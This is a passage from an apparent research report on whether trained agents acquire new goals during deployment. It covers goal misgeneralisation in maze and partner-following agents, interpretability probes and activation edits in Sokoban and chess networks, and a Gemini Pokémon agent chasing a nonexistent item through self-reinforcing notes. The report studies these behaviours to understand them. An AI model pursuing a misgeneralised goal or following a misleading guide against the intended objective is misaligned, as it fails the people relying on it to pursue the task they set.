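How the game displayed the dish also mattered. In the main experiments, six channels of the agent's input showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. When the dish also had only one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust. This fits Brown and Young's finding that agents learn to pursue some features more readily than others, even when the rewards don't favour them.

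Most of the regret-based methods still failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough. When the original training set contained none, they failed unless the adversary could create some itself. Letting the adversary's edits move the cheese anywhere prevented the failure.

In Keys and Chests, the way the adversary estimated regret was another weakness. Regret depends on the best possible return, which nobody can calculate outside simple games, so the adversary used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. If the agent had never done well in a level, its estimated regret there was low and the adversary rarely chose that level. The agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance in levels with few chests, and training with the stronger adversary and this estimate produced worse results than ordinary training.

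*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocks the only route. Existing estimates of regret often miss these difficult levels, and the paper proposes one that finds them more reliably. The experiments measure whether agents can solve new levels, so they don't show whether the better estimate also prevents agents from learning the wrong goal.

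Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used agents without memory, and their main theorems concern policies that depend only on the level and its current state. Their results therefore concern which goal training puts in the weights. The goal of an agent with memory could also depend on its experiences in deployment, so the adversary would have to create those experiences as well as the mazes. For example, if no training level contained another player piling up stones, the guarantee would not cover what the agent did after watching a player do so.

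## Experiments on agents trained to adapt during play

In 2016, two groups of researchers trained agents whose task kept changing, so the agents had to work out during play what to pursue. Both groups then tested their agents on tasks that were not used in training.

### Slow and fast learning

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on many trials. In each trial, the agent plays several episodes of one randomly drawn task, such as finding a target in a maze. The network keeps its memory from one episode to the next but loses it at the end of the trial. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the trial, so it reinforces exploration in the first episode if that improves the later ones.

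The agent never receives a label for the current task. At each step, its input is the new observation, its previous action, the reward for that action, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Different tasks require different actions, so the agent can score well across many tasks only if its actions depend on the history of these inputs.

Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the occasional weight updates as slow learning and the changes in the network's activity as fast adaptation. Fast adaptation can continue after the weight updates stop.

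### Bandits

In the bandit experiments, the agent repeatedly chose among several options, each of which gave 1 point with an unknown probability. Duan and colleagues compared their network with the Gittins index, a hand-designed method that is optimal when play continues indefinitely and later rewards count for less. The table shows total points, averaged over 1,000 problems.

| Options | Choices | Random play | Gittins index | Trained network |
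|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell furthest behind on the largest problem. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, it did as well as that method. The network's memory was therefore large enough, and the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning that set its weights.

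Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, found much the same in bandit tasks with two options. They trained networks for 20,000 episodes, set the learning rate to zero, and tested them on 300 new episodes. The best networks beat two standard bandit algorithms but not the Gittins index. When the researchers removed the reward from the input, performance fell to chance on every bandit task.

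These agents can also give up points to gain information. In another experiment, the agent made five choices among eleven options. Nine options gave 1 point, one gave 5, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, where the exact amount identified the 5-point option. The trained agent chose this last option first and then the 5-point option four times, averaging $0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55$ points. An agent that ignored the clue and tried the other options one by one would average 11. Collecting the clue looks like a subgoal, but the same option held the clue in every training episode, so a fixed habit of starting there would work just as well.

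### New mazes and new pictures

Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a red block in small mazes, using a first-person view. They tested it on 1,000 newly generated mazes and let it play each one more than once. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any in its training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. The agent occasionally forgot where the block was and searched for it again.

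Wang and colleagues discuss a similar agent that took about 100 steps to reach a goal object for the first time in an episode and about 30 steps on later visits. A network without memory did not improve in this way. In both experiments the agent already had the goal of reaching the target, and during play it learned only where the target was.

A third experiment comes closer to giving the agent a new target. Wang and colleagues adapted it from a 1949 study of monkeys by the psychologist Harry Harlow. On each trial the agent saw two pictures, which swapped sides at random, and chose one by turning towards it. Throughout an episode, choosing one of the pictures earned 1 point and choosing the other lost 1 point. The agent had never seen any of the test pictures before. Its first choice could only be a guess, but from the second trial onwards a successfully trained agent always chose the picture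 that earned the point. With the better of two network designs, 43% of training runs at the best settings reached this level.

A network with fixed weights can therefore spend an episode seeking a picture that did not appear in its training. This is a new goal in sense 2, because training had rewarded the agent for finding out which picture gave a reward and then choosing it. The agent also needed to observe the reward, since nothing else showed which picture was correct.

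### What could replace the reward

Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat this kind of adaptation as goal inference. Let $w$ be a possible task, and let $x_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ be the state, action and reward at step $t$. The probability of each task, given what has happened so far, is

$$p(w \mid \text{history}) \propto p(w)\, p(x_0 \mid w) \prod_t P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t, w)\; R(r_t \mid x_t, a_t, x_{t+1}, w).$$

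The factor $P$ measures how well a task explains the world's responses to the agent's actions, and $R$ measures how well the task explains the rewards. If the agent cannot observe rewards, $R$ drops out and $P$ remains.

In the picture experiment, the display behaves the same whichever picture is rewarded, so $P$ is equal for both tasks. Without $R$, the probability of each task would stay at one half however long the agent played. The bandit agents' performance fell to chance for the same reason. But in the building with two doors, the colour of the flashes depends on the task, so an agent can identify the right door without observing a reward.

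Humplik and colleagues built an environment where both rewards and observations give the agent evidence about its task. The agent controls a rolling ball that has to visit tiles on a 3-by-3 grid in a hidden order, one of 704 possible orders. It earns a point the first time it completes each further part of the sequence. The tiles also light up while the ball follows the correct order and go dark when it makes a mistake. To help the agent learn, the researchers trained part of its network to predict the hidden order, using the correct order as the training target. The agent didn't need to be given the order during tests, and its estimate became more precise each time it found another correct tile.

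The agent could in principle work out from the lights alone which order to follow. But the researchers also let it see the rewards, so their results don't show whether it could have done so without them. An agent that trains with both cues might learn to rely on the reward and ignore the lights. If engineers want it to infer its task without reward in deployment, it is safer to hide the reward from its observations during training as well, while still using it to adjust the weights.

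The agents were also worse at inferring orders left out of training. Even when trained on more than 600 orders, they did not fully generalise to the rest.

### A dispute about what emerged

In 2020, Adam Scholl and Rohin Shah drew different lessons from this research in an online discussion. Scholl had heard an interview with Matt Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist who co-wrote *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. Botvinick recalled his group's surprise when a network trained by one learning algorithm turned out to be running another. Scholl thought this was a fairly clear case of a learned optimiser, and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce them.

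Shah, who later co-wrote the paper on goal misgeneralisation, thought the result followed from basic theory. The best policy for a bandit problem has to use past payoffs, and reinforcement learning usually finds policies close to the best. So we should expect a trained policy to respond to past payoffs, whether we call this learning or conditioning on observations.

They agreed that learning takes place in the network's activity while its weights stay fixed, but Shah denied that this reveals what kind of procedure the weights encode. In the picture experiment, for example, an agent could learn from experience without searching through plans. It could choose perfectly from the second trial onwards by repeating its last choice if that choice was rewarded and switching pictures if it wasn't.

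Scholl thought some of the other results, such as agents reliably finding targets in new mazes, were harder to explain without something like search. In another experiment, each first choice usually led to one place and occasionally to a different one. When the agent found a reward in the less likely place, its next choice was the one that usually led there, as a planner's would be. But Wang and colleagues suspect that their network did this without planning, because a suitable summary of past events would produce the same choices.

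Shah's position is stronger on this evidence, but all of it concerns behaviour. Researchers would have to look inside the networks to find out whether any of them search.

Another participant in the discussion made a distinction more relevant to new goals, between an agent that locates the current task within the range covered by training and one that learns a task outside that range. The bandit results suggest that these agents mostly do the former. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of options whose reward probabilities added up to 1, so a bad result from one option was evidence in favor of the other. These networks did well on many new pairs of the same kind, including some with probabilities that were not used in training. When the two options were unrelated, they did worse than networks trained on unrelated options.

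Neither Scholl nor Shah argued that the agents' final goals had changed. On either account of the mechanism, the agents still behaved as though they were pursuing the reward they observed.

### Following a bad guide

The agent that followed a misleading partner around coloured spheres also had to work out its task in each episode. Shah and colleagues describe how, in some training episodes, a bot visited the spheres in the correct order and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to keep visiting the spheres in the same order after the bot had gone. An agent can therefore pick up a target from another player's behaviour and remember it once that player has left.

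In the tests, the partner stayed for the whole episode. When the partner went to a wrong sphere every time, the agent followed it and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent still found its way skilfully around obstacles, whereas turning its view upside down made it break down and get stuck near the edge of the map.

The partner gave the agent a new route but probably not a new goal. The agent's inclination to follow was already in its weights, so this is a new goal only in sense 1. The route is a new target in sense 2, like the orders the agent had taken from its partner in training. The change since training was that following no longer led to reward.

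The agent carried on even though it could see its negative rewards. One possible explanation comes from the formula for goal inference. The partner had always been right in training, so an agent that had learned to infer its task from those episodes might assign zero probability to its partner being wrong. As with the green door, no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Another possible explanation is that training included an extra objective of predicting the partner's relative position, which may have made the partner especially easy for the network to track. Neither explanation has direct support from the experiment.

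A better test for a lasting new goal would be to remove the misleading partner halfway through. If the agent kept following the wrong order, and stopped when researchers cleared its memory, it would have taken an objective from the partner and retained it without further prompting. This would resemble the imagined agent that kept piling up stones after the other player had gone, but it would be a weaker case because training had rewarded this agent for remembering and repeating what its partner did.

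Shah and colleagues mention a proposal to train the agent with a wider range of partners, so that it learns which ones to follow. This might work while the agent can observe its rewards, but if it learned to judge partners only by the rewards from following them, it would lose that ability in a deployment without reward.

### Changing the weights without reward

The agents described so far adapted through memory alone. Engineers can also let an agent's weights change in deployment without giving it any reward. *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for doing this when the world has changed how it responds to the agent's actions. For example, a robot might have a worn motor and no instrument to measure how well it is doing its job.

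Their method extends an earlier one, MAML, which trains a set of starting weights that a small amount of further training can adapt to a new task. In MAML, this further training needs rewards. NoRML replaces them with a learned function, $A_\psi(s, a, s')$, which takes a state, an action and the state that followed, and estimates how helpful the action was. As *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, the weights for task $i$ are

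$$\phi_i = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat{J}_i(\theta, D_i),$$

where $\theta$ is the set of starting weights, $\theta_{\text{offset}}$ is a learned adjustment, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $D_i$ is a record of states and actions that contains no rewards. The last term uses $A_\psi$ to shift the weights towards actions that it rates highly.

Suppose a robot veers right because its right wheel has weakened. The record shows that equal power to both wheels no longer moves it in a straight line. If $A_\psi$ has learned from similar cases that extra power on the weak side helps, the update will make the robot more likely to apply it. The robot will then drive straight again, towards the same destination as before.

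The goal stays the same in this example while the weights change. Reward shaped $A_\psi$ during training, and $A_\psi$ then guides adaptation in deployment. It stands in for reward, as in the invented example of the agent that learned to value stones. But engineers built $A_\psi$ in deliberately, so NoRML shows that such a mechanism can work, not that ordinary training would produce one.

A more recent method blurs the line between weights and memory. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, built agents in which the memory is itself a small model, with weights $M$ that change at every step of play. At each step, the network turns its latest input into two lists of numbers, $k$ and $v$, and adjusts $M$ so that the small model $f_M$ gets better at predicting $v$ from $k$:

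$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_M \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2,$$

where the gradient is taken at $M_{t-1}$ and $\eta_t$ is the size of the step.

The rest of the network's weights stay fixed after training, and $M$ returns to its starting value at the beginning of each episode. For this report's question, $M$ is therefore better regarded as memory. Its update only stores information about the input and does not include reward as a quantity to maximise. How the agent uses that information depends on the fixed weights.

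On two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, these agents succeeded more than half the time at kinds of task they had not been trained on. This is stronger evidence of flexibility than success with a new maze or a new picture. But the agents still observed their past rewards, and in these tests they could also see the coordinates of the goal, so the results do not show that they could work out what to do without such information.

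Switching off the reward guarantees a stable goal only if the weights also stop changing. Weight updates without reward might change an agent's goal if the signal used in place of reward reinforced something other than the intended goal. For example, the CoinRun critic assigned high value to the end wall, but this had no effect on the agent's behaviour once training had stopped. In a hypothetical case where engineers had kept adjusting the actor towards whatever the fixed critic rated highly, the agent might have learned to stay by the wall. Its goal would then have changed in sense 4, without any reward in deployment.

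### When reward and training never stop

The tree-chopping agent is at the opposite extreme from an agent with fixed weights and no reward. Shah and colleagues ran it in 256 copies of a 10-by-10 grid, each with ten trees to begin with, and never stopped the rewards or the weight updates. If fewer than ten trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

$$\max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right),$$

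where $n$ is the number of trees left. This comes to about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one, but only one in a million with none.

At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. Training gave it a reason to chop less only once it was skilled enough to clear the grid.

To study the agent's later change to sustainable chopping, the researchers measured how readily versions from different stages of training chopped trees. They used separate 200-step tests in which felled trees were replaced at once. The early version chopped even when there were very few trees, while the later one held back. Chopping never depleted the trees in these tests, so the difference probably came from the versions' weights. A frozen copy of the early version would presumably have kept clearing the grid.

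Continued training did not always help the agent. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered, because it had no way left to earn a reward.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should nevertheless keep learning. Their argument covers systems that still receive reward and operate in a world too complicated for any fixed policy to handle perfectly. They accept that a program that has completely solved checkers need not keep learning, but a ride-hailing system has reason to, because each match between a driver and a passenger changes where drivers will be next. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that learned from its matches as it made them, and the company credited it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

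One argument for continual learning is that goals can change after deployment. A company may adopt new priorities, or a regulator may impose a new safety rule. On this argument, people make such changes by altering the reward, and the agent's behaviour follows as its weights adjust. An agent with fixed weights and no reward cannot respond this way. It can adopt the new goal only if the change appears in its observations, for example as a written instruction, and if training has prepared it to act on such information.

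## Evidence from inside game-playing networks

Scholl and Shah disagreed about what kind of procedure a network's weights encode, and behaviour alone could not show who was right. Researchers have since looked inside several game-playing networks for goals and plans. Their methods can also help show whether a target that appears during play is something in the network that causes the behaviour or only an observer's description of it.

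### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an observation, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. If an agent with fixed weights acquired a goal during play and stored it inside its network, the goal would have to be in these activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from the activations. For each possible answer $k$, such as "the agent will go left next", it computes a score

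$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of numbers that the probe has learned from labelled examples. The answer with the highest score is the probe's guess. If the guesses are usually right on new examples, the activations contain the fact in a form that is easy to read.

A probe's success may not mean much if the fact it decodes is already obvious from the observation. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the raw observation, or on the activations of an untrained network, and check that it does worse.

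Even a probe that beats this baseline may have found information that the network doesn't use. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives two possible reasons why activations might help predict what an agent will do. The agent may have stored a plan in them, or they may just describe the game in a form that is easier to learn from. Similarly, the critic in CoinRun gave high estimates near the end wall, but these had no effect on where the agent went.

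An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations while the network is running and watches what the agent does. One way is to add the probe's own numbers,

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

which makes the activations look more as they do when $k$ is true. If the network relies on what the probe found, the agent should now act as if $k$ were true. Researchers also set activations to zero or replace them with activations from another run, which they call activation patching.

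### A crafting game

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and it earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Many achievements depend on others. For instance, the agent needs a crafting table to make a pickaxe, and it needs wood to make the table. An agent that set itself subgoals could therefore use them often.

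In a preliminary study, a researcher trained a network with about 5 million weights on this game for a billion steps and then looked for its current goal. The network takes in a series of past observations, so it has a memory in which a goal could persist. The researcher trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with.

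The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible step clear. An agent that has wood and is standing next to a crafting table will probably make something, whether or not it has stored an intention to do so. When the researcher added the probes' weights to the activations, the agent did not start pursuing other goals.

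Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as one only for killing cows or one only for placing stone on water, while discouraging large changes to the weights. The researcher then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. When the researcher transferred two sets of weights at once, the agent usually pursued both goals.

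The researcher concluded that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals, not a general ability to plan that someone could redirect to any goal. For example, the weights for gathering coal may just strengthen habits useful for gathering coal. The probe results are weak evidence that the agent had no stored goal, because it could have stored one in a form that a linear probe can't read, or one that none of the four probes covered. The successful changes came from further training with reward, so they count as new goals in sense 4.

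### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues were more successful at editing activations. About halfway through, their cheese-seeking maze network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. By comparing mazes with the cheese in different places, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. They then checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly, though not entirely, through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

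The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network. The agent often walked past the real cheese to the place that matched the edited activation. Sometimes it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. It was also harder to send to places far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

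Some edits worked in only one direction. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. If each vector simply controlled how strongly the agent is drawn to the cheese or the corner, both adding and subtracting it would change the agent's behavior.

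These edits may give the agent a false belief about where the cheese is rather than a new goal. That description seems better, because subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese. Either way, the agent pursues a target that isn't in its observations, and its weights don't change.

However, the researchers supplied the target, and they had to repeat the edit at every step because the network has no memory. The experiment shows that the network can support such a change of target, but gives no reason to think that anything in ordinary play would cause one.

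The same applies to a more ambitious experiment in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025). The researchers took a network trained to predict sequences of actions and added controllers that change its activations about halfway through its layers. Each controller makes the network pursue one subgoal. When the researchers switched the controllers on in the right order, the network completed new and longer tasks without retraining. This is a lot of new behaviour from fixed weights, but the network did not supply the controllers or the correct order.

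### Plans in Sokoban

The best evidence that a network can produce new targets without outside editing comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent must push four boxes onto four target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several researchers have studied a type of recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. Its designers gave it no planning program and no model of the game.

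Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Each had 160 parameters and used the activations for a single square, so it could hardly have been solving the puzzle itself.

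Together, the probes' outputs form a map of routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the map predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. In some levels, the network began with a route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed the target it was going to push a box to.

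Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to favour the long route, which the agent would not normally take. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent itself took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with about 30% when they added random numbers of a similar size. They got it to push a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with at most 32% with random numbers.

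These levels were simple and made for the experiment. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar network on hard levels from a standard collection. The table shows how well four of the paper's probes predicted the agent's behaviour, and how often editing the activations changed that behaviour as intended. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the prediction score, F1, and a perfect score is 100.

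| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target it will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

An observer would most naturally describe the agent's current subgoal in terms of the next box and the next target. The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing the representation it detected had almost no effect. The network seems to store routes for the boxes, and the subgoal is implicit in those routes.

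Many of the failed edits to box routes would have pushed a box somewhere it would get stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted an edit as successful if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. If they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and the agent went back to solving the level.

Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. This looks like a pointless new goal, but training apparently favoured circling because it gives the network more time to plan. The agent's plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable times, and letting the network run for six steps before it had to move eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

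In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of how the network does this. They found 59 channels that hold the plan directly. A high value at a square in a "down" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go down. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends on a plan it keeps in memory.

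The weights build this plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a little at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another can form. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimiser of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues described. They regard the strength of its activations as a learned measure of value, which differs from the training reward. The reward penalises every step, but longer routes do not have weaker activations. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target first. The researchers were able to use this fact to make the network take the longer of two routes.

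It is less certain whether the network really searches. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it does not, because they found no sign that it compared the values of several plans. The later work found competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them. This is closer to search, but the selection depends partly on which route forms first and on built-in biases between directions.

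Even without settling that question, the experiments show that a network with fixed weights can form, store and revise targets during play. The network sees only the board, not its reward. "Push this box to that target" is a new goal in sense 2. It also meets the stricter, internal notion of a goal better than any example from behaviour alone, because researchers can find the plan and change what the agent does by editing it. But the aim in every level is still to get boxes onto targets. The weights start routes at whatever target squares are on the board, so the network never has to work out that it should aim for them.

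### Look-ahead in chess

A network can also work out a plan without keeping it in memory. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program combines this network with a separate search through possible moves, but Jenner and colleagues removed the search and used only the move the network recommends after processing the board once.

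The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move. If the network looks ahead, information about that second move should affect its choice of the first.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this one square at a time. They altered the board slightly to change the best move, then copied one square's activations from the altered board into a run on the original. In one layer, doing this for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds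 by only 0.55 on average.

A probe could also identify, with 92% accuracy, where the second move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these results to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the evidence was weaker for later moves. It also reports puzzles in which the network considered two lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other.

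The version of the network in these two studies takes only the current position as input, so it cannot store a plan from one move to the next. It may still seem to follow a plan over several moves, because it can compute the same continuation again from each new position.

Later work on the same network showed that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the activations to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

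*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a newer Leela network. The network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and an immediate checkmate only 28.8%. Lin, Jin and colleagues traced this misranking to an excessive emphasis on defence.

A researcher who finds a plan or an objective inside a network therefore still has to show that it controls the output. One part of a network can override another in most situations but not in an unfamiliar one. If the overridden part was directed at a goal, the agent would then seem to acquire a goal that had been in its weights all along, which is a new goal in sense 1.

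### How to look for an acquired goal

None of these experiments tested for a new goal in sense 3, a lasting objective that was not among the agent's training tasks. The maze, Sokoban and chess networks each trained on a single task, so storing a record of the goal would have helped them little. An agent whose task changes from episode to episode would be a better subject. Researchers could, for example, search the sphere-visiting agent's memory for the order of spheres it copied from its partner, edit that order, and see whether the agent follows the edited version.

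Even if it did, the target would belong to a task that training had prepared the agent for. To demonstrate sense 3, researchers would need to find an objective that was not part of the training tasks and had entered the agent's memory through ordinary play. They could then copy that memory into a second agent with the same weights but none of the first agent's experience. If the second agent pursued the same objective, and stopped when they cleared its memory, the objective must have been stored in the memory.

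## Language-model agents whose goals are held in text

A language-model agent keeps much of the information about its goals as ordinary text, which people can read, edit, or copy into another agent. In a game-playing network, researchers have to decode activations to find a goal. The language-model agent usually writes some of its text itself, so it can record a goal and return to it later.

### Text as memory

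A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. A developer can turn it into an agent by adding a program called a harness. At each step, the harness assembles the text for the model, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, and adds the result to the text for the next step. The text normally begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and the agent's assigned goal, followed by a record of what has happened so far.

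The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record grows too long, the harness drops old messages or has the model write a summary to replace them. Some harnesses also let the model keep lists of goals, facts or instructions, which they show it again at later steps. Adding the system prompt $p$ to the earlier formula for a policy with memory gives

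$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, m_t, o_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t, o_t, a_t),$$

where $g$ is the harness's procedure for updating the memory $m_t$ after each observation $o_t$. The output $a_t$ can be a note as well as a move in a game, so the model influences what it will read next.

The recurrent agents that adapt during play have the same structure as these language-model agents, but their memory is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on training. Text can express almost any goal, including goals that never came up in training. The language model still only conditions on its input, so deleting a note from that input removes the note's effect.

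*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness in which the agent can create, edit and delete notes that hold instructions, facts or procedures. Some of these notes remain available in later sessions. The harness also keeps a stated goal in place until the agent has completed it. The agent can add to its original system prompt but can't rewrite it. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats all such systems as a fixed model inside a changing harness, and defines learning as acquiring new behaviour through updates to the harness.

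### The search for tea

In March 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang began a live stream of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game Pokémon Blue. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system prompt stated the model's goal, which was to beat the game. A summary replaced the detailed record every 100 turns, and the model compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns. The model also kept a written list of three main goals and several smaller ones, such as exploring or improving its team.

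Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model, called Guidance Gemini, criticised the first copy's play and suggested what to do next. According to Zhang's own description, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), this advice came from what the model had learned in training, not from an official guide, and could often be wrong.

The agent set itself many sensible subgoals. In one run, it lost to Misty, an opponent who uses water-type Pokémon. It then spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon that are strong against that type, and won the rematch. It finished the game after 813 hours. A second run, with a newer version of the model and a finished harness, took 406.5 hours.

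Gemini also pursued at least one impossible goal. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and hands it over. In later remakes, the guard wants tea, an item that does not exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

Tea was a new target, but the agent wanted it only to get past the guard, which it wanted only in order to win. The search for tea was therefore a mistaken subgoal, which is a new goal in sense 2. The mistake came from the weights, since the model had presumably read in training about the remakes, where looking for tea would have been correct.

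*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between two failures: an agent may lose its goal because the goal no longer appears in the text it reads, or it may keep the goal but connect it to the wrong object. The tea search resembles the second failure, since Gemini still had the goal of satisfying the guard but connected it to the wrong drink.

The second run also suggests that the agent had a false belief. Zhang told the model to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. Google reports that this at least partly worked, because the agent avoided several mistakes of this kind. An instruction to ignore old knowledge should help an agent that is wrong about the guard, but there is no obvious reason it would change an agent that values tea for its own sake. The second run also used a newer model and harness, which may have contributed to the improvement.

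### When notes go wrong

The false belief lasted a long time partly because the agent kept rereading it. Google calls it "context poisoning" when misinformation spreads through the goal list and the summaries. If the model writes "find the tea" in its goal list, it sees that line at every step, so the next summary is likely to mention the tea too. Guidance Gemini reads the same text and has the same weights, so it may endorse the plan instead of correcting it. The agent then has several notes that seem to confirm one another but all come from the same error.

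Poisoned notes kept the agent working on impossible or irrelevant goals. It once proposed walking in and out of a house, hoping a guard would move. It also adopted a strategy of letting all its Pokémon faint, which sent it back to the nearest Pokémon Center and cost it half its money, when it could have tried to walk out. Google also reports anecdotally that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans.

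Anthropic's Claude models seem to have had similar trouble with Pokémon Red. *on getting unstuck* describes asking Claude Opus 4.7 for its favourite examples of getting stuck in the game. The model said the common theme was that it had written down a false belief and then acted as though it were true. This is a model's interpretation of how several Claude versions played, so it is weaker evidence than a record of the notes.

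The search for tea remained a subgoal, because the agent stopped looking once it got past the guard and went on to win the game. If it had kept looking, the tea would have become a goal in its own right. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would probably still classify the search as goal drift, which it defines as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. But a subgoal can take up nearly all of an agent's time without replacing the goal it serves.

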